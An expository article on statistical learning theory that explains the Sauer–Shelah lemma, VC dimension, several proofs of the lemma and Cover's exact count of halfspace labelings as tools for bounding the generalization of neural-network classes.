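# The Sauer–Shelah lemma and the counting of halfspace labelings as a way to bound neural-network classes

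## What is counted and why a count bounds the error

The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a theorem of combinatorics, bounds the number of ways a family of yes-or-no rules can label a finite set of points. The bound depends only on the number of points and the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. Statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new ones, relies on the lemma because most of the models people train contain infinitely many rules. For example, a classifier that splits space with a flat boundary can place that boundary in infinitely many positions, but on any particular thousand points those positions produce only finitely many different labelings, and the lemma bounds their number. Many neural networks consist largely of units that switch on and off along flat boundaries, so multiplying this count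 over the units gives a bound for the whole network.

### Training error and true error

A spam filter receives each email as a point x, a list of d numbers, and outputs a label of 1 for spam or 0 for anything else. A *sample* is a collection of n emails with their correct labels, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution D. A *labeling* of the sample is any assignment of 0 or 1 to each of its points, right or wrong, so n points have 2ⁿ labelings. Older papers call a labeling a "dichotomy."

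A model's *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of all functions it can compute as its weights vary. Training picks one function h from H. The *training error* of h is the fraction of the n sample points that h labels wrongly. Its *true error*, which we care about but cannot measure directly, is the probability that h labels a fresh point from D wrongly.

If someone chose h before looking at the sample, its training error is probably close to its true error. Each sample point acts like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the true error, and the training error is the average of n tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the probability that the two errors differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, this bound is about 0.0007.

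This argument fails after training, because training picks h for doing well on the sample. Suppose a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times. Any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten heads, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%, and that person's ten heads are not evidence of skill. A guarantee that holds after training therefore has to show that training error and true error are close for every function in H simultaneously, including whichever one training chooses. This property is called *uniform convergence*.

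### The bound for a finite class

When H contains finitely many functions, say |H| of them, uniform convergence takes two steps. Call a function misleading if its training error and true error differ by ε or more on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality each function is misleading with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The union bound, which is just the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their chances, then gives at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²) for the probability that H contains any misleading function at all. Set this equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

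|training error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this proof and notes that it does not require the correct labels to come from any function in H. The proof also needs no assumption about D or how training works.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a much larger class raises the margin only slightly. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.014 for a single function, 0.023 for a thousand functions and 0.030 for a million. If some function in H labels everything correctly and training finds an h with no training errors, a different bound applies, which shrinks faster as n grows. A function with true error above ε labels n independent points correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn). By the union bound, the true error of h is then below (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n with probability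 at least 1 − δ. For a thousand functions and the same n and δ, this is 0.001, compared with 0.023 from the first bound.

### Infinitely many weights, finitely many labelings

Weights are real numbers, so a model with even one weight usually has an infinite H, which makes the bound infinite too. The bound becomes finite if we count only the weight values a computer can store, using, say, 32 bits for each weight. A flat-boundary classifier on 10 inputs has 11 weights, hence at most 2³⁵² settings, and with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives a margin of about 0.11. This bound is valid, but switching to 64-bit storage raises the margin to about 0.16 even though the classifier is practically the same, so |H| is a flawed measure.

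Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *Measuring “richness” in H*, attribute the looseness to the union bound. Adding probabilities is accurate only when the events rarely happen together. Two classifiers with almost the same boundary will usually label the sample identically, so they have the same training error, and if that error is misleading for one, it almost certainly is for the other. The union bound still counts the probability of this shared failure twice, and for a continuum of near-identical classifiers it counts it infinitely many times.

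The remedy is to group functions by the labeling they produce on the sample and count the groups. There are at most 2ⁿ groups, however large H is. Counting groups is not enough by itself, because two functions in the same group have the same training error but may differ on points outside the sample, and so may have different true errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) solved this problem in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* by comparing the sample with a second, hypothetical sample of the same size, so that only labelings of the 2n points in the two samples matter.

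A finite count is not enough, because the margin also depends on how fast the count grows with n. If it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ, then substituting it for |H| in the formula above gives a margin of √((n·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n)), which stays above 0.58 no matter how large n is. If it grows polynomially, like a fixed power of n, its logarithm grows like ln n and the margin shrinks to zero.

### Growth function, shattering and VC dimension

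The number of labelings a class produces can depend on where the points lie, and D is unknown, so the theory uses the worst case. The *growth function* Π(n) is the largest number of labelings that H produces on any n points. A class *shatters* a set of n points if it produces all 2ⁿ labelings of that set. The *VC dimension* v is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

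Proving that v is at least 3 requires only one set of three points that the class shatters, even if it fails to shatter other triples, but proving that v is less than 4 requires showing that the class shatters no set of four points.

Thresholds on a line are the simplest nontrivial example. The function with threshold a outputs 1 when x > a and 0 otherwise. Any n distinct points cut the line into n + 1 gaps, counting the two unbounded ends. Moving a within a gap changes no label, but moving it to another gap does, so there are exactly n + 1 labelings and Π(n) = n + 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so the VC dimension is 1.

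An interval function outputs 1 between two adjustable ends, a < b, and 0 elsewhere. To label at least one point 1, the ends must lie in two different gaps. There are n(n+1)/2 ways to choose two of the n + 1 gaps, and each choice picks out a different run of consecutive points. Adding the labeling that is 0 everywhere gives Π(n) = 1 + n(n+1)/2, the count that Bloch and colleagues derive. Intervals shatter any two distinct points. On three points they miss only the labeling 1, 0, 1, which Kanade uses in *Computational Learning Theory* to show that the VC dimension is 2.

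| Points n | Thresholds | Intervals | All labelings, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Each class produces all 2ⁿ labelings of n points when n is at most its VC dimension, and far fewer than 2ⁿ as n grows beyond it. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a general bound. A class of VC dimension v produces at most Φ(n,v) = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,v) labelings of n points, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Thresholds (v = 1) and intervals (v = 2) reach this bound exactly.

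Some natural classes produce every labeling of arbitrarily large sets of points. One example is the class of functions on the plane that output 1 inside some convex region and 0 outside it. For any labeling of n points on a circle, the polygon whose corners are the points labeled 1 is convex and contains none of the other points, so the class produces that labeling. This works for every n, so Π(n) = 2ⁿ and the VC dimension is infinite. Counting labelings gives no useful bound for such a class.

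### Why the number of parameters is not the VC dimension

A class's VC dimension often equals its number of parameters, but not always. Thresholds have one parameter and VC dimension 1, and intervals have two parameters and VC dimension 2. Lecture notes from UC Irvine also list circles in the plane (three parameters, dimension 3) and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes (four parameters, dimension 4). According to the same notes, letting the rectangles rotate adds a fifth parameter but raises the VC dimension to 7.

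A much worse failure needs only one parameter. Let the class consist of the functions sgn(sin(ax)), which output 1 where sin(ax) is positive and 0 where it is negative, with a single real number a to adjust. Zhao cites it as a class of infinite VC dimension, since a large a makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match any pattern on well-chosen points. An explicit choice shows how. Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on down to 10⁻ᵐ, and pick any labels y₁, …, yₘ for them. Set

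a = π·(1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over all i with yᵢ = 0).

At the point x = 10⁻ʲ, the terms of ax with i > j are even multiples of π, which leave the sine unchanged. The term i = j is present only if yⱼ = 0, and it adds exactly π, which flips the sign. The remaining terms, together with the leading 1, add up to a positive amount smaller than π/8, too little to change the sign again. So the sine is positive at exactly the points with label 1. For the labels 1, 0, 1 on the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the recipe gives a = 101π. The values of ax are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive.

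Since m was arbitrary, the digits of a single real parameter a can encode any number of labels. So no formula in the number of parameters alone can bound the VC dimension of every model, and any bound for neural networks in terms of their weights has to use what the units compute.

### Halfspaces, ReLU units and networks

A *halfspace* is a classifier that outputs 1 where w·x + b is positive and 0 elsewhere. The input x has d coordinates, w has d weights, w·x is the sum of each coordinate times its weight, and the bias b is a single number. The boundary w·x + b = 0 is a hyperplane, which is a point when d = 1, a line when d = 2, and a plane when d = 3. Papers on neural networks call a halfspace a linear threshold function or threshold unit. The class of halfspaces has d + 1 parameters, and its VC dimension also happens to be d + 1.

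A *ReLU* (rectified linear) unit computes max(0, w·x + b), which is zero on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 and rises linearly on the other. Its output is a real number, so there are no labels to count directly. But the unit is on, meaning its output is positive, exactly where the halfspace with the same w and b outputs 1. Recording whether the unit is on at each sample point therefore gives a halfspace labeling, though the labeling leaves out the size of the output.

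In a *feed-forward network*, signals never loop back. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) describes it as a directed graph without cycles, with the inputs at one end, a single output node at the other, and a function at every node in between, called a hidden unit. In the common layered form, each unit takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. A network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and one output unit has k(d + 1) weights and biases in the hidden layer and k + 1 at the output, for a total parameter count of W = k(d + 1) + k + 1. For classification, a ReLU network usually assigns label 1 when its output is positive.

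### History

The count of halfspace labelings came before the general lemma. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, gave the number of labelings that hyperplanes through the origin can produce and credited the underlying geometry to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. The 1965 journal version made the count well known. In the Soviet Union, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis wanted a law of large numbers for whole classes of events so that they could build learning algorithms. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved results that they had drafted by July 1966 and announced in 1968. According to Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, the 1968 note probably left out the proof of the combinatorial lemma because of a three-page limit. The 1971 proof gave a sum with one more term than necessary.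 In 1972, Norbert Sauer proved the bound without that term while answering a question from Paul Erdős, apparently unaware of the statistical use. Shelah (1972), in *A Combinatorial Problem; Stability and Order for Models and Theories*, was working in mathematical logic. The lemma often carries Micha Perles's name as well. Sauer had heard that Shelah asked Perles for a proof, that both forgot about it, and that Shelah then asked again, as he recalled in Bottou (2011), *About the origins of the VC lemma*. In 1989, Baum and Haussler extended the counting to neural networks, bounding the labelings of a network of threshold units by multiplying the bounds for its separate units. They concluded that, leaving aside constants and logarithms, 90% accuracy takes about ten training examples per weight.

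## Bounding the number of labelings from the VC dimension: the Sauer–Shelah lemma

For a hypothesis class of finite VC dimension v, the Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the growth function at every sample size n:

Π(n) ≤ Φ(n,v) = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,v).

Φ(n,v) is the number of subsets of n points with at most v elements. If n ≤ v, this counts every subset, so the bound is 2ⁿ and excludes no labelings. If n > v, it leaves out at least one subset, so the bound is less than 2ⁿ, and for fixed v it is a polynomial in n of degree v. A class with v = 3 produces at most 176 of the 1,024 labelings of ten points, and at most 166,751 of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ labelings of a hundred. At n = 10,000, the logarithm of the count, which sets the error margin, is at most about 25.8, compared with 6,931 for a class that produces every labeling.

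Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a growth function either equals 2ⁿ for every n or is at most nᵈ + 1 for some fixed d. No class can therefore have a growth function that grows like 2^√n, which is eventually smaller than 2ⁿ but larger than any polynomial.

Missing at least one labeling on every small set can rule out most labelings of a larger set. Ten points contain 210 sets of four. If the VC dimension v is 3, the class misses at least one labeling on each of those sets, and each missing labeling of four points rules out 64 labelings of all ten. These exclusions overlap heavily, so their sum doesn't give the number of labelings ruled out. The lemma guarantees that, however they overlap, they rule out at least 848 of the 1,024 labelings.

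### From labelings to shattered sets

A clean proof counts sets instead of labelings. Given a sample of n distinct points, we replace each labeling by the set of points it labels 1, so 011 becomes {x₂, x₃}. The labelings the class produces on the sample then form a family F of subsets. F shatters a set T if every subset of T is the intersection of T with some member of F, which is equivalent to the earlier condition. Every nonempty family shatters the empty set, because the empty set's only subset is itself.

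In 1985 Alain Pajor proved the stronger statement that every finite family F shatters at least |F| sets. To derive the lemma, let F be the set of labelings that a class of VC dimension v produces on a sample of n points. F shatters no set of more than v points, and the sample has only Φ(n,v) subsets of at most v points, so |F| is at most Φ(n,v). This holds for every sample of n points, so it also bounds the maximum over all such samples.

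Pajor's inequality also gives a better bound than the lemma on samples where the class shatters fewer subsets than its VC dimension allows. Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3, so the lemma bounds the number of labelings of a hundred points by 166,751. If the points all lie on one line, halfspaces shatter no three of them, because no halfspace labels the outer two 1 and the middle one 0. Pajor's inequality then lowers the bound to 5,051, while the true number of labelings is 200.

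### Pajor's induction

Karlin (2017, *Lecture 3*) and Chan (2021, *Sauer–Shelah lemma*) both prove Pajor's inequality by induction on the size of F. If F has one member, it shatters only the empty set, so both sides of the inequality equal 1.

Now suppose F has at least two members and the inequality holds for all smaller families. Choose a point x that belongs to some members of F but not all, which is possible because two different sets differ in at least one point. Let F₁ consist of the members that contain x, and F₀ of those that do not. Both are nonempty and smaller than F, so F₀ shatters at least |F₀| sets and F₁ shatters at least |F₁|. Since |F₀| + |F₁| = |F|, we only need to show that F shatters at least as many sets as the number shattered by F₀ plus the number shattered by F₁.

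Neither half can shatter a set containing x, because shattering such a set requires some members that contain x and some that don't. F shatters every set T that either half shatters, because each half is part of F. If only one half shatters T, then T adds one to the halves' combined count of shattered sets and one to F's count.

A set T that both halves shatter counts twice in the total for the halves but only once in the total for F. F makes up the difference by also shattering T ∪ {x}. For any subset A of T, F₀ has a member that meets T in exactly A and leaves out x, and F₁ has a member that meets T in exactly A and includes x. So F produces both A and A ∪ {x} on T ∪ {x}, and therefore shatters it. Neither half shatters T ∪ {x}, so it was not already counted. Therefore F shatters at least |F₀| + |F₁| = |F| sets.

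Karlin gives the example family {011, 110, 101, 100, 111} of labelings of three points. Splitting on x₁ puts 011 in F₀ and the other four in F₁.

| Set T | F₀ shatters T | F₁ shatters T | F shatters T |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | yes | yes | yes |
| {x₁} | no | no | yes |
| {x₂} | no | yes | yes |
| {x₃} | no | yes | yes |
| {x₂, x₃} | no | yes | yes |
| {x₁, x₂} | no | no | no |
| {x₁, x₃} | no | no | no |
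| {x₁, x₂, x₃} | no | no | no |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Both halves shatter the empty set, so F also shatters {x₁}. F does not shatter {x₁, x₂} or {x₁, x₃}, because no labeling in F labels either pair 0, 0. F has five members and shatters five sets, so Pajor's inequality holds with equality here. The lemma with v = 2 gives only the weaker bound Φ(3,2) = 7.

Pajor's inequality can also be strict. The two labelings 00 and 11 on two points shatter three sets, ∅, {x₁} and {x₂}. *Shattered Sets and the Hilbert Function* (2015) pairs the inequality with a matching lower bound, calls the result the Sandwich Theorem, and cites four works that found it independently. The lower bound on the size of F is the number of sets T on which F produces all labelings while the labels of the other points stay fixed. For 00 and 11, only the empty set qualifies, so the lower bound is 1, the true size is 2, and the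 upper bound is 3.

### Induction on the sample size

Most textbooks prove the lemma directly, without Pajor's inequality. Kanade removes one point x from the sample. Each labeling of the remaining n − 1 points extends to x in one way or in two, so the number of labelings of all n points is the number on n − 1 points plus the number that extend both ways. The number on n − 1 points is at most Φ(n−1,v), by induction. The labelings that extend both ways cannot shatter v points, because the class would then shatter those v points together with x, which makes v + 1. So there are at most Φ(n−1,v−1) of them. The two bounds add up to exactly Φ(n,v):

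Φ(n,v) = Φ(n−1,v) + Φ(n−1,v−1).

Thresholds on a line illustrate the recursion. They produce n labelings of n − 1 points. If we add a point x, only the labeling that switches from 0 to 1 in the gap around x can be extended with either label for x, so the count rises by one, to n + 1.

### Which classes reach the bound

No bound that depends only on n and v can be smaller than Φ(n,v), because the class of all functions on the line that output 1 on at most v points and 0 everywhere else attains it. This class shatters any v points but cannot label v + 1 points all 1, so its VC dimension is v. On any n points it produces exactly the labelings with at most v ones, and there are Φ(n,v) of those. Füredi and Pach (1992), in *Traces of Finite Sets*, use this family to show that the lemma is tight, and add that many others reach the bound, such as the family of all sets with at least n − v elements.

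The bound is tight in the sense that some class attains it, but other classes produce fewer labelings. The class containing only the constant functions 0 and 1 has VC dimension 1 and produces two labelings of any 100 points, while Φ(100,1) is 101. Halfspaces in the plane produce at most 14 labelings of four points, one fewer than the bound Φ(4,3) = 15. So Φ(n,v) is only an upper bound on the number of labelings a model produces, and finding the exact number requires a separate count.

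Another proof, found independently by Péter Frankl and Noga Alon, shows why the sets of at most v elements form the worst case. Füredi and Pach present it as a series of push-downs. A push-down at a point i removes i from each member of F that contains it, unless the smaller set already belongs to F. No two sets merge, so the size of the family stays the same, and the new family shatters no set that the old one did not. Repeating this with other points until nothing changes produces a *down-set*, a family that contains every subset of each of its members.

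*Standard monomials and extremal point sets* (2019) notes that a down-set shatters exactly its own members. So the original family shatters at least as many sets as the down-set has members, which gives Pajor's inequality again. If the original family has VC dimension v, every member of the down-set has at most v elements, so the down-set is largest when it contains all sets of at most v elements.

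Written as sets of indices, Karlin's family is {2,3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1} and {1,2,3}. Pushing down on point 1 turns {1,2} into {2}, {1,3} into {3} and {1} into ∅, but leaves {1,2,3} unchanged because {2,3} is already present. Pushing down on point 2 turns {1,2,3} into {1,3}, and pushing down on point 3 turns {1,3} into {1}. The result is ∅, {1}, {2}, {3} and {2,3}, which are the five shattered sets in the table.

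The match is exact here because the family shatters no more sets than it has members. In general, the down-set consists of |F| of the shattered sets. Anstee, Rónyai and Sali introduced a stricter, ordered notion of shattering, under which a family F always shatters exactly |F| sets. *More Shattering News* (2026) proves that these order-shattered sets are the members of the family that down-shifting produces.

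### A proof by linear algebra

The lemma also follows from a fact about polynomials. Chang and Fang (2025), in *VC-Dimension vs Degree*, treat each labeling of n points as a list of n zeros and ones. Any real-valued function f of such lists can be written in exactly one way as a polynomial with no repeated variable in any term, such as 2 + x₁ − 3x₂x₃. Its degree is the largest number of variables in any term. Suppose f is not zero everywhere, and let S be the set of variables in a term with the most variables. Chang and Fang prove that the labelings where f is nonzero shatter the points whose variables are not in S.

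Fixing the variables outside S to any values leaves the coefficient of the product over S unchanged, because only a longer product could reduce to it, and f has none. The function that remains is therefore not zero everywhere, so f is nonzero on at least one labeling with the chosen values outside S. This holds for every choice of values, so the labelings where f is nonzero shatter the n − D points outside S, where D is the degree of f.

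Now let F be a family of VC dimension v, with v < n. Suppose a polynomial has degree at most n − v − 1 and vanishes on every labeling outside F. It must be zero, because otherwise F would shatter at least v + 1 points. So the values of such a polynomial outside F determine it completely. These polynomials form a vector space of dimension Φ(n, n−v−1), with one dimension for each product of at most n − v − 1 variables. There are 2ⁿ − |F| labelings outside F, and that many values cannot determine a space of larger dimension. It follows that

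|F| ≤ 2ⁿ − Φ(n, n−v−1) = Φ(n,v),

where the last step holds because choosing i points amounts to leaving out the other n − i.

Thresholds on three points, for example, produce the labelings 000, 001, 011 and 111. Their VC dimension is v = 1, so the relevant polynomials have the form a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₃. The missing labelings are 010, 100, 101 and 110. If a polynomial of this form vanishes on all four, then 100 and 101 give d = 0, 100 and 110 give c = 0, and 010 then gives a = 0, so b = 0 as well. Forcing all four coefficients to be zero takes at least four missing labelings, so a family of VC dimension 1 on three points has at most 8 − 4 = 4 members.

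Frankl and Pach published a linear-algebra proof of the lemma in 1983. They built a table with a row for each member of F and a column for each set of at most v points, and entered 1 where the member contains the set and 0 elsewhere. If the rows were linearly dependent, F would shatter v + 1 points. So the rows are independent, and F has at most Φ(n,v) members, the number of columns. Anstee, in *Extremal Set Theory*, teaches a 1997 proof by Smolensky. Chang and Fang describe their argument as close in spirit to the earlier algebraic ones. Its obstruction is more direct, and it also proves that the VC dimension of a family and the degree of the function that is 1 on the family and 0 off it add up to at least n. The lemma alone does not give this relation. For a family of VC dimension 10 on 100 points, the degree must be at least 90, while combining the lemma with the usual bound on how often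 a low-degree polynomial can vanish gives only 53.

### Shifted indices and other kinds of output

Sources end the sum at different points, usually because they measure different things. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the smallest sample size at which the growth function falls short of 2ⁿ, which is v + 1 in today's terms. Their 1971 sum runs up to that number, so it has an extra term. *On the density of sets of vectors* (Alon, 1983) states Sauer's result for families that shatter no set of m points, and its sum stops at m − 1, which is v. Füredi and Pach use both conventions in the same survey. *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, an article on Léon Bottou's website, ends Sauer's sum at h − 1 and calls h the VC dimension, but the formula is correct only if h means v + 1.

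Setting n = v checks where the sum should stop. The class shatters some set of v points, so a correct bound must be at least 2ᵛ. A sum that stops at v − 1 gives 2ᵛ − 1, which is too small. A sum that stops at v + 1 gives a valid but loose bound. For intervals on a hundred points, it gives 166,751 instead of 5,051. The article on Bottou's site calls the difference unimportant for learning theory, which is right for large v because one more term barely changes the logarithm. For intervals, where v = 2, the extra term raises the natural logarithm from 8.5 to 12.0.

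A more serious error is applying the lemma to real-valued outputs, such as those of a ReLU unit, rather than to a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether the unit is on.

Having finitely many outputs is not enough for polynomial growth either. Suppose a class assigns one of q labels to each point, and let d be the size of the largest set on which it produces all combinations of labels. Chang and Fang use their method to recover a theorem of Karpovsky and Milman, which bounds the number of labelings of n points by the sum of C(n,i)·(q−1)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to d. With two labels, the factor (q−1)ⁿ⁻ⁱ is 1 and the sum is Φ(n,d). With three labels, ten points and d = 3, the bound is 33,024 instead of 176, and it grows exponentially with n. The number of labelings can also grow exponentially. For example, a class that assigns labels 0 and 1 freely but never uses the label 2 has 2ⁿ labelings,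 although d = 0 because it never produces all three labels on any point.

### Machine-checked proofs

The proof checkers Lean and Isabelle have both verified the lemma. The *Shattering families* file in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, contains Pajor's inequality and a theorem, named Sauer–Shelah, that bounds the number of shattered sets by the binomial sum up to the VC dimension. Combining the two gives the usual statement, which bounds the size of the family itself. Keskin (2022), in *Sauer-Shelah Lemma*, proved the general and standard versions in Isabelle. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a Lean project, has a version for the growth function of a hypothesis class, the form that learning theory uses.

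The lemma deals only with finite sets, but formalizing the step from the count to a probability of error raises a measurability problem. The proof needs the probability that some function in the class does much worse on a second sample than on the first. When the class has uncountably many functions, this event may not be a Borel set, the kind of set to which probabilities are ordinarily assigned. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, proved, with a Lean formalization, that the event still has a well-defined probability if the output depends measurably on the weights and the input together and the correct labels come from a measurable function. Halfspaces and ReLU networks satisfy the condition on outputs because their formulas use only sums, products and comparisons.

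## Counting the labelings of halfspaces

Halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma they produce at most Φ(n, d+1) labelings of n points. The true maximum is 2·Φ(n−1, d). For fixed d, the lemma's bound grows like n^(d+1) and the true maximum like n^d, so the bound is too large by a factor that grows linearly in n. A direct count gives the exact number of labelings and shows how it depends on where the points lie.

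### Why the VC dimension is d + 1

Halfspaces shatter the d + 1 points consisting of the origin and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. In the plane these are the corners of a right triangle, and in higher dimensions they are the corners of a simplex. Let y₀ be the desired label, 0 or 1, at the origin, and yᵢ the desired label at the point whose i-th coordinate is 1. UC San Diego's *Math 281C Homework 3 Solutions* gives weights that amount to wᵢ = yᵢ − y₀ and b = y₀ − 1/2. Then w·x + b equals y₀ − 1/2 at the origin and yᵢ − 1/2 at the i-th point, so it is positive exactly where the label should be 1.

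Halfspaces in d dimensions cannot shatter any set of d + 2 points, because any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect (Radon's theorem). The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

The proof of the theorem in lecture notes from the University of Washington uses numbers α₁, …, α_{d+2}, not all zero, such that the sum of αᵢxᵢ is the zero vector and the sum of the αᵢ is zero. Such numbers exist because the first condition gives d linear equations, one per coordinate, and the second gives one more, for d + 1 equations in d + 2 unknowns. Let P be the set of points with positive αᵢ and N the set of the others. Moving the terms of N to the other side of both equations and dividing by the sum of the positive αᵢ gives a point q that is a weighted average of the points in P and also of the points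 in N.

No halfspace can label every point of P as 1 and every point of N as 0. The value of w·x + b at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points. Since q is a weighted average of points in P and also of points in N, w·x + b would have to be both positive and at most zero at q. So every set of d + 2 points has a labeling that no halfspace produces.

For the corners of a square, αᵢ is 1 at two opposite corners and −1 at the other two. The groups are the two diagonal pairs, and q is the point where the diagonals cross. For a triangle with a fourth point inside it, the groups are the three corners and the inner point.

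Homogeneous halfspaces, which have no bias, have VC dimension d. They shatter the d standard basis vectors because the sign of each wᵢ can be chosen independently. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with coefficients not all zero equals the zero vector. Splitting the vectors by the sign of their coefficients rules out a labeling in the same way as before.

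### Turning points into hyperplanes

We can count the labelings of n points by homogeneous halfspaces in D dimensions exactly by fixing the points and letting the weight vector w vary. For each point x, the weight vectors with w·x = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin of weight space, perpendicular to x. Weight vectors on one side of it give x the label 1, and those on the other side give it the label 0. The n hyperplanes cut weight space into regions. Two weight vectors in the same region produce the same labeling, while two in different regions are separated by at least one hyperplane and so disagree on at least one point. The number of labelings therefore equals the number of regions.

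In two dimensions, n nonzero points, no two on the same line through the origin, give n lines through the origin of weight space, which cut it into 2n sectors. As w turns through a full circle, each point's label changes twice, which again gives 2n labelings.

Let R(n,D) be the number of regions when the points are in general position, which for homogeneous halfspaces means that any D or fewer of them are linearly independent. The literature usually writes C(n,D), which is easy to mistake for a binomial coefficient. According to *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967), Jakob Steiner proved the count in two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli later extended it to any dimension.

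### The recursion and its solution

Suppose n hyperplanes are in place and we add one more. It cuts some of the existing regions in two and leaves the rest whole, so the number of regions rises by the number it cuts. The new hyperplane is itself a space of dimension D − 1, and the n old ones cross it in subspaces through the origin, also in general position. They divide it into R(n, D−1) pieces, and each piece cuts exactly one old region. Hence

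R(n+1, D) = R(n, D) + R(n, D−1).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the same equation from labelings. If a boundary that realizes a labeling of the first n points can pass through the new point, a slight shift puts the new point on either side, so the labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so R(n, D−1) labelings extend in two ways. The usual inductive proof of the Sauer–Shelah lemma has the same form, but it only bounds each number from above.

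A single point can have either label, so R(1, D) = 2 for every D ≥ 1, and R(n, 0) = 0. The recursion then fills in a table in which each entry is the sum of its left neighbor and the entry above that neighbor.

| Dimension D | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 32 |
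| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 52 |

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020), in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, solve the recursion by counting paths. Going back from R(n,D) to the first column takes n − 1 steps, and each step either keeps D or lowers it by one. A path that lowers it i times ends at R(1, D−i), which is 2 if i is less than D and 0 otherwise. There are C(n−1, i) such paths, so

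R(n, D) = 2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, D−1)] = 2·Φ(n−1, D−1).

A halfspace with a bias in d dimensions is a homogeneous halfspace in d + 1 dimensions, because w·x + b equals the inner product of (w, b) and (x, 1). Setting D = d + 1 in the homogeneous count therefore gives 2·Φ(n−1, d) labelings. General position now means that no d + 1 points lie on a common hyperplane, so in the plane no three points lie on a line.

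*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) uses the count with a bias to bound the number of distinct directions into which the hidden units' weights settle when a very wide ReLU network trains with noisy updates. It says the count is exact if and only if every d or fewer points are linearly independent, but that is the condition without a bias. The points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) satisfy it, yet they lie on one line, so halfspaces with a bias produce only 6 of their 8 labelings. The upper bound on the number of directions holds whether or not the count is exact.

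R(n,D) leaves out weight vectors that put a sample point exactly on the boundary. With a bias, this loses no labelings, because boundary points have label 0, and lowering b slightly keeps them at 0 without changing any other label. Without a bias, it can lose some. For example, w = 0 labels every point 0, which may be impossible for any other weight vector if the points surround the origin.

*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang, 2013) proves that any n points in d dimensions have at most 2·Φ(n−1, d) labelings, whether or not they are in general position. The proof uses the same recursion, but as an inequality, because old hyperplanes that cross the new one in the same place divide it into fewer pieces. Points in general position attain this bound, so the growth function of halfspaces is exactly Π(n) = 2·Φ(n−1, d).

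### Points on a curve

A special arrangement of points shows why the count is 2·Φ(n−1, d). Kowalczyk (1993), in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, places n points along the curve (t, t², …, t^d) at increasing values of t, and describes each labeling by the first point's label and the gaps between neighboring points where the label changes. On this curve, w·x + b is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so it changes sign at most d times. Conversely, for any choice of at most d of the n − 1 gaps, some polynomial of degree at most d has one root in each chosen gap and no other real roots, so it changes sign only there. There are two choices for the first label and Φ(n−1, d) choices for the gaps, which gives 2·Φ(n−1, d) labelings.

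A hyperplane meets the curve in at most d points, so points on the curve are always in general position. The recursion gives the same number of labelings for any other arrangement of equally many points in general position.

### What the lemma loses

In the plane, the exact maximum, the lemma's bound and the number of all labelings compare as follows.

| Points n | Exact, 2·Φ(n−1, 2) | Lemma, Φ(n, 3) | All labelings, 2ⁿ |
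|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 92 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 9,902 | 166,751 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 999,002 | 166,667,501 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

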